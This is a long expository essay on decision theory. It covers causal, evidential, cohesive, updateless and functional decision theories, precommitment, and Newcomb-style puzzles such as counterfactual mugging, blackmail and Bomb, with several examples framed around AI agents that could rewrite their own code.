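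The automaton description fits some ways of binding an agent better than others. An agent has nothing left to decide if its hands are tied or its code returns "one box" without further calculation. But an agent facing a $2,000 fine for taking both boxes still compares the two acts using CDT, and takes one box because that now pays better. So a bound agent can rationally decide to take one box if the binding works by changing its incentives.

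### Whether the lack of binding excuses a theory

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that it doesn't count against a theory if it leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this claim the Binding Principle and shows that it has consequences its proponents may not welcome.

Defenders of EDT point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Defenders of CDT answer with cases in which EDT does badly, such as the transparent boxes. In another case, due to Arntzenius, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether you will win it. If an EDT agent is told it will win, it prefers the Red Sox, since winning $2 is better than winning $1. If it is told it will lose,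 it still prefers the Red Sox, since losing $1 is better than losing $2. So it bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 overall, while a CDT agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

An EDT agent that could bind itself would commit in advance to backing the Yankees and to taking only the full transparent box, so under the Binding Principle neither case counts against EDT. But Newcomb's problem still counts against CDT if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because no commitment by the agent can affect that forecast. In that case, a CDT agent would take both boxes and get only $1,000 even if it could bind itself.

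Meacham rejects the principle anyway, by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, a man will die tomorrow if he is in the city named in Death's appointment book. Death filled in the book weeks ago, using a reliable prediction of where the man would go. Once the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death is there and that Damascus would be safer, and the reverse if he decides on Damascus. In a longer version, he starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. If he follows CDT, he walks back and forth for four hours, even though he is tired and thirsty and could have foreseen this.

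Some philosophers reply that the instability would vanish if the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, which would also give him a 50% chance of survival. Meacham objects that this is a different problem, since the man has different options and Death can no longer predict his choice, so CDT's handling of it is irrelevant to its advice in the original. He makes the same objection about binding. Eve would have been fine with a binding device, but then she would have been in a different situation. Similarly, nobody excuses a theory's bad advice to ignorant people on the ground that omniscient people would avoid it.

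Schwarz accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, since he has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents do need a capacity to randomise. Meacham seems right that an agent's lack of an ability can't by itself excuse a theory. But his argument doesn't count against the advice that an agent should obtain a binding device if it can. He also concedes that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding, so his case against CDT and EDT requires a rule that does better without it.

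### Cohesive decision theory

The rule he offers tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. A decision problem, in his sense, consists of the agent's current probabilities, its current utilities and the acts available to it. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every decision problem, so it is a policy that covers everything the agent might come to believe and want. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy S is:

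- CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) · iu(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, ic is the agent's initial probability function, and iu is its initial utility function. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w conditional on the agent's acting in accordance with S; in the causal version, it is the initial probability that w would result if the agent did so. According to cohesive decision theory, an agent should perform the act that the strategy with the highest CoEU assigns to its present problem.

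Much depends on what counts as initial. Meacham considers three readings of ic. It could be the first set of probabilities the agent ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to give those any special authority. He prefers to read it as the probabilities the agent *ought* to have with no evidence whatever, which philosophers call ur-priors. On the third reading they are the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. He also gives a variant for agents that are unsure what their initial probabilities were and that care about what they value now:

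- CoEU₂(S) = Σ_i cr(ic_i) Σ_w ic_i(w : S) · u(w)

In this version, cr is the agent's current probability function, u is its current utility function, and each ic_i is a candidate for its initial probabilities. The agent evaluates a strategy using each candidate, then averages the results, giving more weight to the candidates it now thinks are more likely.

A follower of the evidential version takes only the full transparent box, even while looking at the million. Doing so requires no earlier plan, warning or special willpower, which brings the theory close to Wei Dai's UDT. In Satan's Apple, cohesive theory permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces but doesn't require her to. In that respect it is weaker than the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman, which require her to stop if she has already planned to.

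People have asked Meacham why anyone should act on initial probabilities when they have better ones. He answers that a strategy takes current probabilities as an input, so the agent does use what it has learned. He adds that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, the objection assumes what is in dispute. That is fair, but the case for the theory then depends on how well its verdicts match intuition, and some of them match badly. Meacham himself mentions an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so cohesive theory recommends going. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. The theory ranks strategies on the assumption that the agent will stick to them, so it is a risky guide for anyone who might not.

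### Spohn's early decision

Wolfgang Spohn defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades, then changed his mind while remaining a causal decision theorist. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, distinguishes the act from the decision that causes it, which the literature usually treats as one. Taking one box can't affect a prediction already made. But a decision reached before the prediction could cause both the prediction and the act. In that case, deciding to take one box makes the predictor likely to fill it, so causal decision theory recommends that decision. Spohn applies the same reasoning to Kavka's toxin puzzle.

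Spohn illustrates the idea by altering the story of the smokers with a genetic lesion. In his variant, the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Someone who knew this should try not to have the desire, and so not smoke.

For this to work, "being decided" must include an intention to keep the decision until the time comes, and a refusal to reconsider it or even entertain the thought of reconsidering, as Spohn says it does. The decision must also come early enough, but in the usual version of the problem the participant hears about the game only when the boxes are already on the table. Spohn suggests that a rational participant was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as you may have long had a settled view on whether polar bears live in Africa without ever having asked yourself. He acknowledges that this may be the weak part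 of his account.

Spohn's comparison supports less than he needs. Someone can have a standing disposition to take one box without having thought about it, and a predictor could detect that disposition. But causal decision theory recommends the early decision because it affects the forecast, so the recommendation applies only to someone who still has that decision to make. Spohn's diagram gives no reason to take one box to a person who reaches the boxes without this disposition.

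### Whether precommitment is trivially programmable

A commenter on the post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* complains that Spohn assumes genuine precommitment is possible and, as far as the commenter can tell, never argues for it. The commenter says that when the moment arrives, you still have to decide whether to follow through, and your past self's decision is only a suggestion. The commenter later compares it to a close friend's recommendation, which you may ignore.

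Another commenter replies that precommitment is trivially possible, because any program that computes decisions by some theory can be given a memory of commitments and an "if" statement. The program then checks for a stored commitment for the situation and runs the theory only if it finds none. The complainant answers that the point was about humans and that an AI might well have this ability. The reply is that humans precommit successfully all the time, and that occasional failure no more discredits precommitment than occasional irrationality discredits decision theory.

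The program shows that a machine can be built to keep commitments, but whether an agent running it is bound depends on who can edit the memory. If the agent can use CDT to review its stored commitments when it sees the boxes, it will delete the entry and take both boxes. To prevent this, the "if" statement has to run before any such review, and the agent must be unable or unwilling to change that order. The entry also has to match the situation, so someone must have foreseen at least the type of case. If these conditions are met, the software is bound about as securely as Ulysses was.

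The evidence that people can bind themselves is mixed. The post's author reports acting on earlier decisions that overrode the feelings of the moment, such as stopping to rest so that the determination to cover 100 miles could overcome fatigue. The complainant points to people who swear to do the dishes tomorrow and then don't. Neither example is quite what Spohn needs, because the tired traveller and the reluctant dishwasher both think, on reflection, that they ought to carry on. A CDT agent at the boxes thinks it ought to break its commitment, so its resolve must withstand its own considered judgement as well as its moods.

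### Predictions that come too early

Even if a CDT agent can bind itself perfectly, doing so can't affect earlier predictions. Suppose a CDT program gains the ability to rewrite its own code at noon. One predictor copied the code at eleven and another will copy it at one. Both are 99% accurate, and tomorrow each will present the program with a Newcomb problem. The two problems differ only in when the code was copied. Rewriting at noon can influence only the second predictor's prediction, so the program makes itself take one box from the second predictor and both boxes from the first. Agents built this way average about $990,000 from the second predictor and about $11,000 from the first.

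*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) analyzes a Newcomb problem in which the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The agent signs before the prediction, and signing leads the predictor to expect one box. Without the contract, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent initially considers the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty.

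| Policy | Value by CDT | Value by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The CDT agent signs the contract and then takes one box. The EDT agent refuses to sign because it would take one box anyway and sees no point in spending $300,000 to make sure of it. If the prediction has already been made, signing can't change what is in the box. The CDT agent then values signing and taking one box at only $500,000 − $300,000 = $200,000, so it refuses too.

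The table arguably understates what the contract is worth to a CDT agent. The $501,000 figure depends on the agent giving even odds that the box is full. An agent that knew it would take both boxes without a contract, and that the predictor would probably foresee this, would value refusing at about $11,000. It would then pay up to $989,000 to sign.

Everitt and colleagues prove a more general result than these worked examples, about CDT agents that make a series of choices. Such an agent assigns exactly the same probabilities to its next observation whether it treats its whole future policy or only its next act as the thing it sets by intervention, because later acts don't cause earlier observations. But EDT splits into two theories on this question, since an agent's future policy can be evidence about its situation beyond what its next act reveals. So a CDT agent can't affect an earlier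 prediction simply by thinking in terms of policies. It needs something like the contract, an event that comes before the prediction and helps to cause it.

What an EDT agent knows limits what it will bind itself to do. Meacham imagines an EDT agent whose initial probabilities already reflect what is in the boxes. This agent won't take just one box even if it can bind itself, because it never expects to gain by doing so. Meacham thinks this is less embarrassing for EDT than the case of ordinary transparent boxes, where the agent expects beforehand that taking one box would make it rich and then takes both.

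### Binding oneself before knowing what is coming

One way around the timing limit is to commit early and in general terms. A person could become someone who takes one box in any Newcomb problem, long before they meet a predictor or know whether they ever will. According to Schwarz, Spohn endorses this. Schwarz denies that it is clearly a good idea and describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon offers the usual two boxes but fills the opaque one only if she has found that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone should take both boxes from this demon. People who would take only one in the original problem then get $1,000, and people who would take both get $1,001,000.

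A more careful commitment, to take one box in the original problem and two in the Revenge, doesn't help, because the demon penalises agents who are committed to taking one box in the original. Schwarz thinks neither game is more far-fetched than the other, so without further information about the world nobody can say which disposition leaves an agent better off.

One of his readers replied that people do have such information, because others constantly decide whether to trust us by predicting what we would do. They reward the trustworthy, the reader argued, and demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, and that many everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems once people's utilities include these things. He may be right about friends and neighbours, but his answer is weaker when the chooser cares only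 about money and the other party knows it. A lender might still extend credit to such a person after observing them for a long time and judging that they would repay. Someone who has mostly met predictors like this lender has some evidence in favour of a general commitment, which an agent with no experience of the world would lack.

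## The view that the best prior plan should be followed without any earlier commitment

An agent that first hears of Omega's game after the toss may never have made even a general commitment. According to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, whether or not it ever planned to.

### From resolute choice to updateless choice

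McClennen's resolute choice is close to this view, but it requires the agent to have actually made a plan. If Omega explains counterfactual mugging before tossing the coin, a resolute chooser plans to pay, and if the coin lands tails it hands over the $100 because that was the plan. Omega can foresee this, so the resolute chooser gets the benefit of the paying policy without the commitment device that a sophisticated chooser would need. But an agent that learns of the game only when Omega asks for the money has no earlier plan to follow.

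Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Gauthier with going further in 1994 by proposing that agents choose among whole policies instead of single acts. Gauthier released agents from plans that would leave them worse off than if they had never adopted them. UDT makes no such exception, which matters for threats. In an example from LessWrong, the forum where Dai published his theory, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small amount anyway. Taking revenge now would only add to Alice's losses.

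Standard game theory implies that Bob wouldn't steal from someone who always took revenge, but it rules out Alice's plan to do so because she would have no reason to carry it out after a theft. By Gauthier's test, she may also let the theft go, since making a threat and having to carry it out is worse for her than never having made it. Under UDT, she should take revenge if people rarely steal from vengeful people. Suppose a theft costs her $100 and revenge costs another $1,000. If Bob would steal from a vengeful person with probability 1% and from a forgiving one with probability 50%, the vengeful policy costs $11 on average and the forgiving policy costs $50.

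### The updateless rule

Dai put UDT forward in 2009 as an attempt to combine several ideas from the forum into a theory less prone to paradox. Let w range over possible worlds, let P(w) be the prior probability of w, and let U(w, π) be the utility of how things turn out in w if the agent follows policy π. The rule has two steps:

- Find the policy π that maximises Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π).
- Having observed o, do what π assigns to o.

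The agent uses the observation only at the second step, to determine which of the policy's instructions to carry out. The observation doesn't change the weight of any world. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails therefore still ranks paying above refusing, and pays. Meacham's cohesive decision theory reaches similar verdicts through similar reasoning.

Dai's first version of UDT chose acts one at a time. An agent using it ignored its observation when weighing worlds, but considered only which act would be best in response to that observation. This goes wrong in a case described on LessWrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent thinks its counterpart would choose $10 with probability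 q. Choosing $10 is then worth $10 × q, and choosing $20 is worth $20 × (1 − q), so the agent takes $10 whenever q is above two thirds. Its counterpart may reason in the same way, and both then settle for the smaller sum. An agent using the corrected version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies and always takes $20.

### Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein apply policy selection to an AI system that has become rich by trading stocks. A researcher has read the system's code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after it is deployed, and during that day the system can stop it by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher doesn't want to lose money, so they will deploy the virus only if confident that the system will pay.

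| Policy on finding the virus deployed | What the researcher does | Result for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Deploys the virus | −$100 million |
| Refuse | Doesn't deploy it | $0 |

A CDT agent that finds the virus deployed pays $100 million because refusing would lose it $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. A UDT agent would refuse, so it probably never receives the demand. If the researcher always blackmails agents that would pay, refusing is still the better policy as long as the researcher mistakenly blackmails fewer than two thirds of the agents that would refuse.

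EDT agents are vulnerable to a different demand. In this case, the system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the system would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains this setup and asks for the $100 million.

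Paying can't prevent the scandal, but once the message arrives, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing would be evidence that there is one. The EDT agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. Judged by the prior, this policy is far worse than refusing. It costs 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average, whereas refusing costs 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An EDT agent that chose its policy before updating on the message would refuse, as a CDT agent does anyway.

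### Functional decision theory

Telling an agent to choose among policies does not settle what a policy can affect. Soares and Fallenstein show why this matters by changing the story of the virus so that the researcher copies the system's original code before the system gets a chance to rewrite itself. The system would benefit from being the kind that uses this chance to rule out paying, because the researcher could work that out from the original code.

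A CDT agent leaves its code alone, because it treats the researcher's copy as a separate thing that it can't influence. If the copy would rule out paying, the agent is safe whatever it does now. If the copy wouldn't, the virus is coming, and having ruled out paying will cost the agent an extra $50 million. Depending on what it expects the copy to do, the agent might even pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten. Choosing among policies doesn't help if the agent still thinks its policy has no bearing on what the copy does.

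Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, therefore combines policy selection with a different account of dependence. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a computation. If the same computation runs elsewhere, in a copy or in a predictor's model of the agent, its output there is the same. MacDermott and colleagues express the theory in the notation they use for CDT and EDT, with Π standing for the agent's decision rule:

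- FDT: choose the rule π that maximises E[U | do(Π = π)]

The formula has an intervention on the rule, where the one for CDT has an intervention on the act, and it omits the term O = o. The causal model behind it also differs, because it lets an intervention on the rule change every instance of the computation. With the transparent boxes, an updateless form of CDT would also take only the full box, even without this last difference.

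Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) differ when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent that thinks its twin will cooperate with probability p expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and its twin does the same. An FDT agent compares the 2 it gets if both cooperate with the 1 it gets if both defect, so it cooperates.

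Nobody has worked out in full how to reason about a computation giving an output that it doesn't give. Schwarz raises this problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. To consider taking two boxes, an FDT agent that will take one has to suppose that a mathematical function which returns "one" returns "two" instead. But in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would imply both that the box is full and that it is empty. Schwarz also asks whether the function's answers to other problems should stay fixed under the supposition. He suggests that the agent could more simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes two boxes, which is at least possible.

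Dai doesn't accept FDT's causal graphs either. He prefers to treat the computation's output as evidence, as EDT does, because this seems simpler to him and he knows of no compelling argument for the causal approach. The dispute matters for problems involving twins or copied code, but less for counterfactual mugging, where Omega's response to each policy is part of the problem description.

### Agents that would rewrite themselves

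Perhaps the best-known argument for UDT is that agents following other theories would want to stop following them. Soares and Fallenstein, borrowing a term from Skyrms and Meacham, say that CDT is not "self-recommending". They imagine a CDT agent that will be copied and then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy would inherit the change and each would get 2 instead of 1. If it could rewrite itself only after the copying, it would not, because doing so would no longer cause any change in the copy. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, yet CDT recommends opposite choices.

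*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that designers seem to have little reason to make an agent updateful if it will give up updating at the first opportunity. But according to the post, agents would rewrite themselves to be updateless only about future decisions, and they have no strong reason to undo updates they have already made.

This limit matters for an agent that learns of Omega's game after the coin has landed tails. The agent would use its current beliefs to decide whether to rewrite itself, and according to those beliefs, becoming an agent that pays would lose it $100. So the argument gives a designer a reason to build an updateless agent, and gives an updateful agent a reason to become updateless before the next predictor arrives. But it doesn't give an updateful agent that has already seen tails a reason to pay.

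Whether a theory recommends itself also depends on how others treat the agents who follow it. Schwarz imagines someone who offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones. An FDT agent in that world would do well to adopt a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz replies that defenders of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair for the same reason, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Deciding which problems are fair is hard without first deciding what an agent controls, which is part of the dispute between the theories.

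### Never needing to avoid information

An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before encountering the transparent boxes, but an updateless agent never would. An updateless agent that can see into the boxes can still choose any policy it could have chosen blindfolded, by assigning the same act to everything it might see. It can also choose policies that respond to what it sees. Since adding options can't lower the value of the best one, seeing into the boxes can't make its best policy worse. Good's theorem offers this guarantee, but it no longer holds for updateful agents when predictors are involved.

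Yudkowsky has defended updateless choice against the charge that it makes agents afraid to learn. He argues that learning means responding to new information as one's past self would want, so an updateless agent has no need to stay ignorant. He allows one exception, for cases where somebody punishes the agent simply for learning something.

The critic he was answering agreed that updateless agents can learn, but said that the difficulty returns when the agent must decide in advance how far its acts should depend on what it finds out. More dependence lets it adapt, but also gives others more to exploit. No rule determines the right amount for every prior, so two updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. This seems right, and it limits what the argument shows. An updateless agent expects, by its own prior, not to lose from looking at evidence, but a poor prior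 can still lead it to use that evidence badly.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

The arguments so far appeal to what an agent should want before it sees the evidence. Two participants in online discussions of UDT independently devised a case in which refusing to pay seems to leave the agent worse off even after it has seen the evidence. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. Omega also gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

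| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |

An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead of one that never pays, however the coin lands. So someone who never pays can't use the defense available in counterfactual mugging, that paying would have been better only in a world that turned out not to be real. Yet once the coin has landed, refusing always leaves the agent $100 better off, holding fixed what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The agent is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma with the version of itself that would have seen the other result.

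In this case, what the agent would have done on tails can determine how much money it actually gets on heads. The agent therefore should not disregard everything that depends on the coin having landed differently, as one common defence of refusing to pay the mugger claims. A defender of refusal needs the narrower claim that only *payoffs* in worlds the agent has ruled out are irrelevant. DiGiovanni's view that only the real world matters is a claim of this kind, and the case does not refute it.

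For that reason, the case doesn't show that anyone should pay in counterfactual mugging. One critic pointed out that an agent can pay here purely for its own benefit in the real world. Suppose an EDT agent sees heads. Paying costs $100, but it is also evidence that the agent would have paid on tails. If paying raises the probability of that by more than one percentage point, it is worth more than $100, and the agent should pay. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees tails gets nothing in the real world whatever Omega predicted, so it has no such reason to pay. An agent can therefore consistently pay in the first case and refuse in the second.

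One of the dilemma's inventors accepted that paying in one case doesn't commit an agent to paying in the other. He suggested weakening the link between the two choices by having Omega ask for $200 on tails, so that an agent willing to pay on heads might not be willing on tails. But for an agent that sees heads, paying is still worthwhile if it raises the probability that the agent would have paid on tails by just one percentage point, and two choices made by the same reasoning for similar stakes are probably linked at least that closely. The dilemma counts much less against updating as such than against CDT, whose followers refuse to pay because they can't affect a prediction that Omega has already made.

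### Whether doing better on average makes an act rational

The main example in Schwarz's review of FDT is a person who is blackmailed for a single payment of $1 over something that would ruin them if it came out. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in such a position again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

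A reader objected that if the blackmailer predicted perfectly, no FDT agent would ever face the demand, so Schwarz was counting losses that could never happen. With a fallible blackmailer, the losses are possible but rare, and FDT agents still do better on average. Schwarz replied that he had meant the fallible version, and agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average than purely selfish CDT agents. But he thinks a better test is how each theory performs across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. On that test, CDT generally does better.

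As with the transparent boxes, the result depends on when the count starts. Schwarz's test starts once the demand has arrived, so it leaves out the main benefit of being someone who refuses. Averaging over the whole population, however, gives an agent credit for demands it never received. Schwarz doesn't claim he can prove that his test is the right one.

Schwarz offers another explanation of why refusing can seem right. A proud person may prefer exposing a blackmailer to keeping a secret, in which case refusing is the right choice under CDT. Someone who cares about their twin's prison sentence as much as their own has an ordinary reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. To design an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would give it CDT and concern for others. These motives may well explain many people's feelings about blackmail and about paying the driver in the desert.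 They don't help a selfish agent facing Omega, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

Schwarz also objects to how FDT treats an agent's choice as linked to the choices of other people who follow FDT. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence highly. He should therefore have the child under FDT, so FDT agents in this position lead much worse lives than CDT agents.

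That comparison covers only people who exist. A father who followed CDT would have remained childless, so the contented CDT agents in the story mostly exist because their fathers followed something else. Even so, the example shows how demanding FDT is. The man must accept a miserable life for the sake of a birth that has already happened and that he can't make any more or less likely in the ordinary sense.

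### Whether stability over time needs an argument

LessWrong presents UDT as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency and introduces the problem with an example from behavioural economics. Someone may find $100 in one week as good as $200 in two weeks, yet strongly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year passes, the person's preference for waiting fades, though they have learned nothing new. Most people would call this a defect. Before the toss, CDT and EDT agents likewise endorse paying Omega, but they refuse after it.

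The comparison is weaker than it looks, since the impatient person changes their mind only because time has passed, whereas the agent facing Omega has learned how the coin landed. Changing one's mind on learning something relevant is usually a virtue. Anyone who counts the agent's change as a defect must already think that the news should make no difference to the choice. DiGiovanni's complaint that nobody has given an independent reason for norms of stability over time therefore has some force against this way of motivating UDT.

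A defender of the updateless rule can drop the appeal to stability, because the rule doesn't refer to past selves. But the defender must then explain why the agent should rank plans by its prior when it has better-informed probabilities.

Dai has suggested that part of the disagreement is about values. UDT gives the agent one utility function over whole worlds, which doesn't change with what the agent observes. Many people's values seem to be indexical, meaning that they depend on who and where one is. Selfish people, for example, care about themselves in particular, so learning where they are changes which outcomes they want to promote. UDT can't accommodate such values, which may be why its advice to pay Omega strikes many people as bizarre. Dai doesn't think simply returning to CDT is the answer, because an agent with indexical values that could rewrite itself would have an incentive to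 remove them. He is unsure whether such values are justified.

### A theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes a compromise. Almost everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail, so Schmied suggests committing now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes this "great commitment" will act as FDT recommends, but needn't believe that every such act is rational. Decision theory would still be the study of which choices are rational, while the new subject, "commitment theory", would be the study of how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally.

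Schmied tests the proposal on a version of Bomb, a thought experiment by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn to death. A long-dead predictor forecast which box you would take if you saw a bomb in the left-hand one. It put a bomb there if it predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and otherwise left that box empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

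According to the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of a horrible death, while taking the right-hand box almost guarantees hours of cleaning. Most people accept far greater risks to avoid less trouble. Under FDT, you should therefore take the left-hand box even when you can see the bomb in it. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to FDT.

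The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, but sticking to the policy has a much worse result. One reason to distrust people's reaction to it is that nobody could be so sure of a predictor's accuracy. Schmied notes that a real person who saw the bomb should conclude that they had misunderstood the set-up. But stipulating the accuracy doesn't make the advice feel much better. Many people evidently don't think the prior value of a policy is enough to justify an act that is certain to have a terrible result. Schmied presents the act as loyalty to one's past self, which makes it easier to understand, without calling it the right choice.

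The philosopher Kenny Easwaran drew a similar distinction in a comment on the post. He thinks CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions, one about which act is rational and the other about which decision-making algorithm is. People expect the rational algorithm to produce rational acts, but he thinks Newcomb's problem shows that it may not. He compares this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and judging the rules that people follow.

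Schmied's proposal gives up UDT's distinctive claim that no earlier commitment is needed. Another commenter noticed that the great commitment would make a person updateless only about things they learn after making it. It gives no reason to pay to someone who has just seen Omega's coin land tails and has never made the commitment. For everyone else, it works only if people can bind themselves simply by resolving to do something. Schmied thinks they can, and compares it to telling oneself to get up early. Schmied doesn't favour the new framing either, and expects anyone who tries to justify the commitments in full to run into the same metaphysical questions as before.

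### Whether UDT would choose itself

The argument that UDT is better than CDT because CDT agents would rewrite themselves works only if UDT agents would not want to do the same. A theory "tiles" if agents that follow it would choose to build successors that also follow it. UDT is only conjectured to tile. Abram Demski, who has worked on UDT for years, says he knows of no theorem showing that it does.

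Lukas Finnveden thinks the conjecture is probably false, at least for the evidential form of UDT. An agent's decisions today and next year are different events and may be evidence about different things. Suppose a human programmer is designing a superintelligent AI. The programmer's choices probably correlate with those of other humans and perhaps other evolved species, whereas the AI's later choices may correlate mainly with those of other superintelligences.

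Suppose the AI will have a chance to do distant superintelligences a favour at a loss of 1, and they will do one worth 5 in return if they reason as it does. When the time comes, the AI does the favour because it treats doing so as evidence that they will do theirs. The programmer's decision is no evidence about distant superintelligences, so from the programmer's point of view the favour loses 1 and gains nothing. The programmer would therefore rather build an AI that ignored the correlation. This means that an updateless evidential reasoner in the programmer's position would prefer a successor that isn't one.

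Demski replied that any result about tiling depends on assumptions, so the useful question is when UDT tiles. One could exclude Finnveden's example by assuming that deciding on an act correlates with the same things as deciding earlier to make oneself perform it. Demski finds this assumption natural, since arguments for UDT usually assume that the world responds to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it. Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably rule out his example but thinks it is a big one. He asked whether a human's decision about how to program an AI could correlate with the same things as that AI's decision a thousand years later, made with a computer the size of Jupiter.

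The objection leaves the case against CDT intact, but it takes away a supposed advantage of UDT. Defenders of UDT can't say that it passes the test CDT fails unless they can prove that UDT endorses itself, or at least give plausible conditions under which it does.

Dai himself has become less confident in UDT. In the comments on Matolcsi's 2024 post, he said he no longer fully endorsed it because it had many open problems and someone might find a better approach. He suspected that DiGiovanni's objection fell under a problem already on his list, about indexical values. Another problem on the list is how humans, who can't inspect their own source code, can work out what their decisions correlate with. He was more strongly opposed to building UDT into AI systems because, if the theory does endorse itself, such systems would never abandon it, even if it were wrong.

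In a 2025 exchange, Dai said he didn't want to defend UDT overall. But he still thought the possibility that every mathematically describable universe exists was a powerful motive for something like UDT, even for people unsure whether they all exist. If they do, the worlds an agent has ruled out as its own location are real, and what happens in them could matter to the agent.

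## The view that the agent may itself be the prediction

Updateless decision theory has an agent give weight to worlds it has ruled out. Another approach holds that the agent may not have ruled out as much as it thinks, because it may itself be a simulation run by the predictor. A predictor might forecast a choice by simulating the chooser in detail. The simulated chooser would have the same observations and thoughts as the real one, so an agent facing the boxes couldn't tell which it was. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. An updateful agent that follows CDT could then take only the opaque box for ordinary causal reasons, without any earlier commitment.

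The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005) that a reliable predictor has to work this way. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Someone facing the boxes could base the choice on any stray thought, such as whether the letters in a few childhood memories add up to an odd number. A predictor that never fails would have to foresee those thoughts too, so by Aaronson's definition it would contain a second you.

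Neal likewise thinks that near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, requires simulation, because a decision may depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. His argument assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work and not on what they are made of. A good enough simulation would then be conscious. If simulations had no experiences, anyone who had experiences would know they were not a simulation, and the argument would fail.

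### Newcomb's problem with one simulation

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the simulated participant takes only that box. You assign probability 1/2 to being the simulated participant, and you want the real participant to end up with as much money as possible.

| If you are | Your choice determines | Effect on the real participant's winnings of taking one box instead of two |
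|---|---|---|
| The real participant | Which boxes the real participant takes | −$1,000 |
| The simulation | Whether the opaque box is full | +$1,000,000 |

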